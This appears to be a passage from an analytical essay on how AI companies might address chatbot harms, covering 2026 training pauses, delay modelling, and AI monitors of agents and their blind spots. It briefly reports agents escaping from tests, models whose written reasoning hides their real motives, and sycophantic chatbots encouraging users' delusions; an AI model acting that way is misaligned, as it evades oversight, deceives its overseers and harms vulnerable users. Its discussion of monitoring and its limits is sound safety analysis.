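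METR's newer tests, which include more open-ended work, give Kapoor's view some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the tests and was not surprised that models fell short. The result is a reason to expect slower change in work that depends on judgment. It is less reassuring about delusions, because a chatbot with poor judgment may be more likely to encourage them.

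Governments are also part of society's defences, but they act slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule took effect four months after Grok's victims needed it. Doctors and schools can change what they ask without waiting for a law, but learning what to look for depends on companies sharing what they know.

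### Slowing development

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

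In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years.

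OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work in 2026.

| Company and date | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest training run also went on hold | ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the API |
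| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and the current Claude models |

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after some of its own agents escaped from tests, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

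Six weeks is a long time commercially because, as Amodei points out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

Waiting before using new models for research would probably slow progress more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into better capabilities, and Amodei suggests the law could require 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's estimates of the median delay if companies followed these rules throughout a period of rapid AI progress.

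| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are uncertain. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

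These measures change very little for people already using chatbots. All of them applied to models in development, and Amodei's September essay was about loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A company can slow its most advanced research while still releasing products with weak safeguards. OpenAI announced its first pause on the same day that it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media soon rated an unacceptable risk.

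A training delay could still help indirectly. If some new harms come with new models, spacing the models out reduces the arrival rate, and under Little's law, halving the arrival rate shrinks the backlog as much as halving the repair time. But the company has to use the extra time on the right problem. Six weeks is about a quarter of the time between the GPT-4o rollback and the October update for users in distress, and spending those weeks on better security for the model's files would not help those users.

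Holding back a release would address social harms more directly. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That comes close to releasing models only when their safeguards are ready, although filters against hacking or weapons research don't help someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot. A company could also hold back a model until it passes a sycophancy test, or a new image tool until its safeguards improve.

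A company could also limit how many people use a product. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan in September because it was short of computing power. Companies could do the same while they investigate a harm, but they would probably be much less willing, since a shortage of computing power affects existing customers at once, while a social harm may not affect revenue at all.

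A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays an argument, apparently Anthropic's own, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing. OpenAI says it will seek compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

This objection is weaker for social harms than for the race to build the most capable AI. If one company makes its chatbot less flattering, some users may leave for a more flattering one, but those who stay benefit even if no rival follows. A company therefore doesn't need an agreement with China before it addresses emotional dependence or stops its image generator from undressing people in photos.

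### Using AI to speed up the response

AI progress could also help companies deal with the new problems it creates. OpenAI already uses AI to monitor its own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, and staff are supposed to receive an alert within 30 minutes.

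OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for this. It might hesitate to accept the same extra cost on every ChatGPT reply, especially for free users, but it could use cheap classifiers on most conversations and save the expensive investigation for those the classifiers flag.

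AI investigators could save a great deal of human labour. In the earlier example, a detector flagged about 8.5 million ChatGPT users a week, and checking them would have taken about 35,000 full-time staff. Suppose an AI investigator read those cases first and passed 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false alarms to human reviewers. They would then have about 850,000 cases to check, slightly more than half of them real, which would take about 3,600 staff. At the published price of running Clio, the first reading would cost about $4,200 a week. Even if a careful investigation cost a hundred times as much, it would be far cheaper than employing the reviewers it replaced.

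The investigator would discard about 50,000 real cases a week, in addition to the 56,000 the detector had already missed. A company that can't hire 35,000 people may reasonably accept that, but it should check some of the discarded cases to see what they have in common.

AI speeds up some parts of fixing a deployed system much more than others. A model can write a thousand variations of a jailbreak in minutes, and it could probably help engineers retrain a classifier or simulate long conversations. It is less helpful for deciding what a chatbot should say to someone with a grand theory of physics. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those tasks concerned AI research, so models might do better with mental health, but that work requires similar judgment.

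The slow parts limit the total gain. Suppose a nine-month repair consists of six months of engineering and testing, plus three months in which experts and managers agree on the right behaviour. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the repair takes 3.6 months:

6 ÷ 10 + 3 = 3.6

That makes the whole repair 2.5 times faster. In the backlog example, it would cut the number of open harms from 12 to about 5, or to about 10 if new harms arrived twice as often. But even if the engineering took no time, the repair would take three months. Companies could start some of the slow work earlier, for instance by asking clinicians about a new feature before engineers build it.

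A more serious problem is that an AI reviewer may share the faults of the system it reviews. A model used as a judge may approve the same flattering replies that the other model tends to produce, particularly if both learned from similar data. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad replies. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same reply only 1% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a fault they share, both will miss more than 5% of bad replies. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind would barely lower that rate.

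Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this. Research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. A sycophantic model may have no hidden intention to find, because it can sincerely describe its flattery as encouragement.

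A company can reduce the risk by using an AI reviewer from a different developer, or one trained on clinicians' judgments instead of users' ratings. It also needs people to read some of the conversations the reviewer didn't flag, or they will never see the harms it can't recognise.
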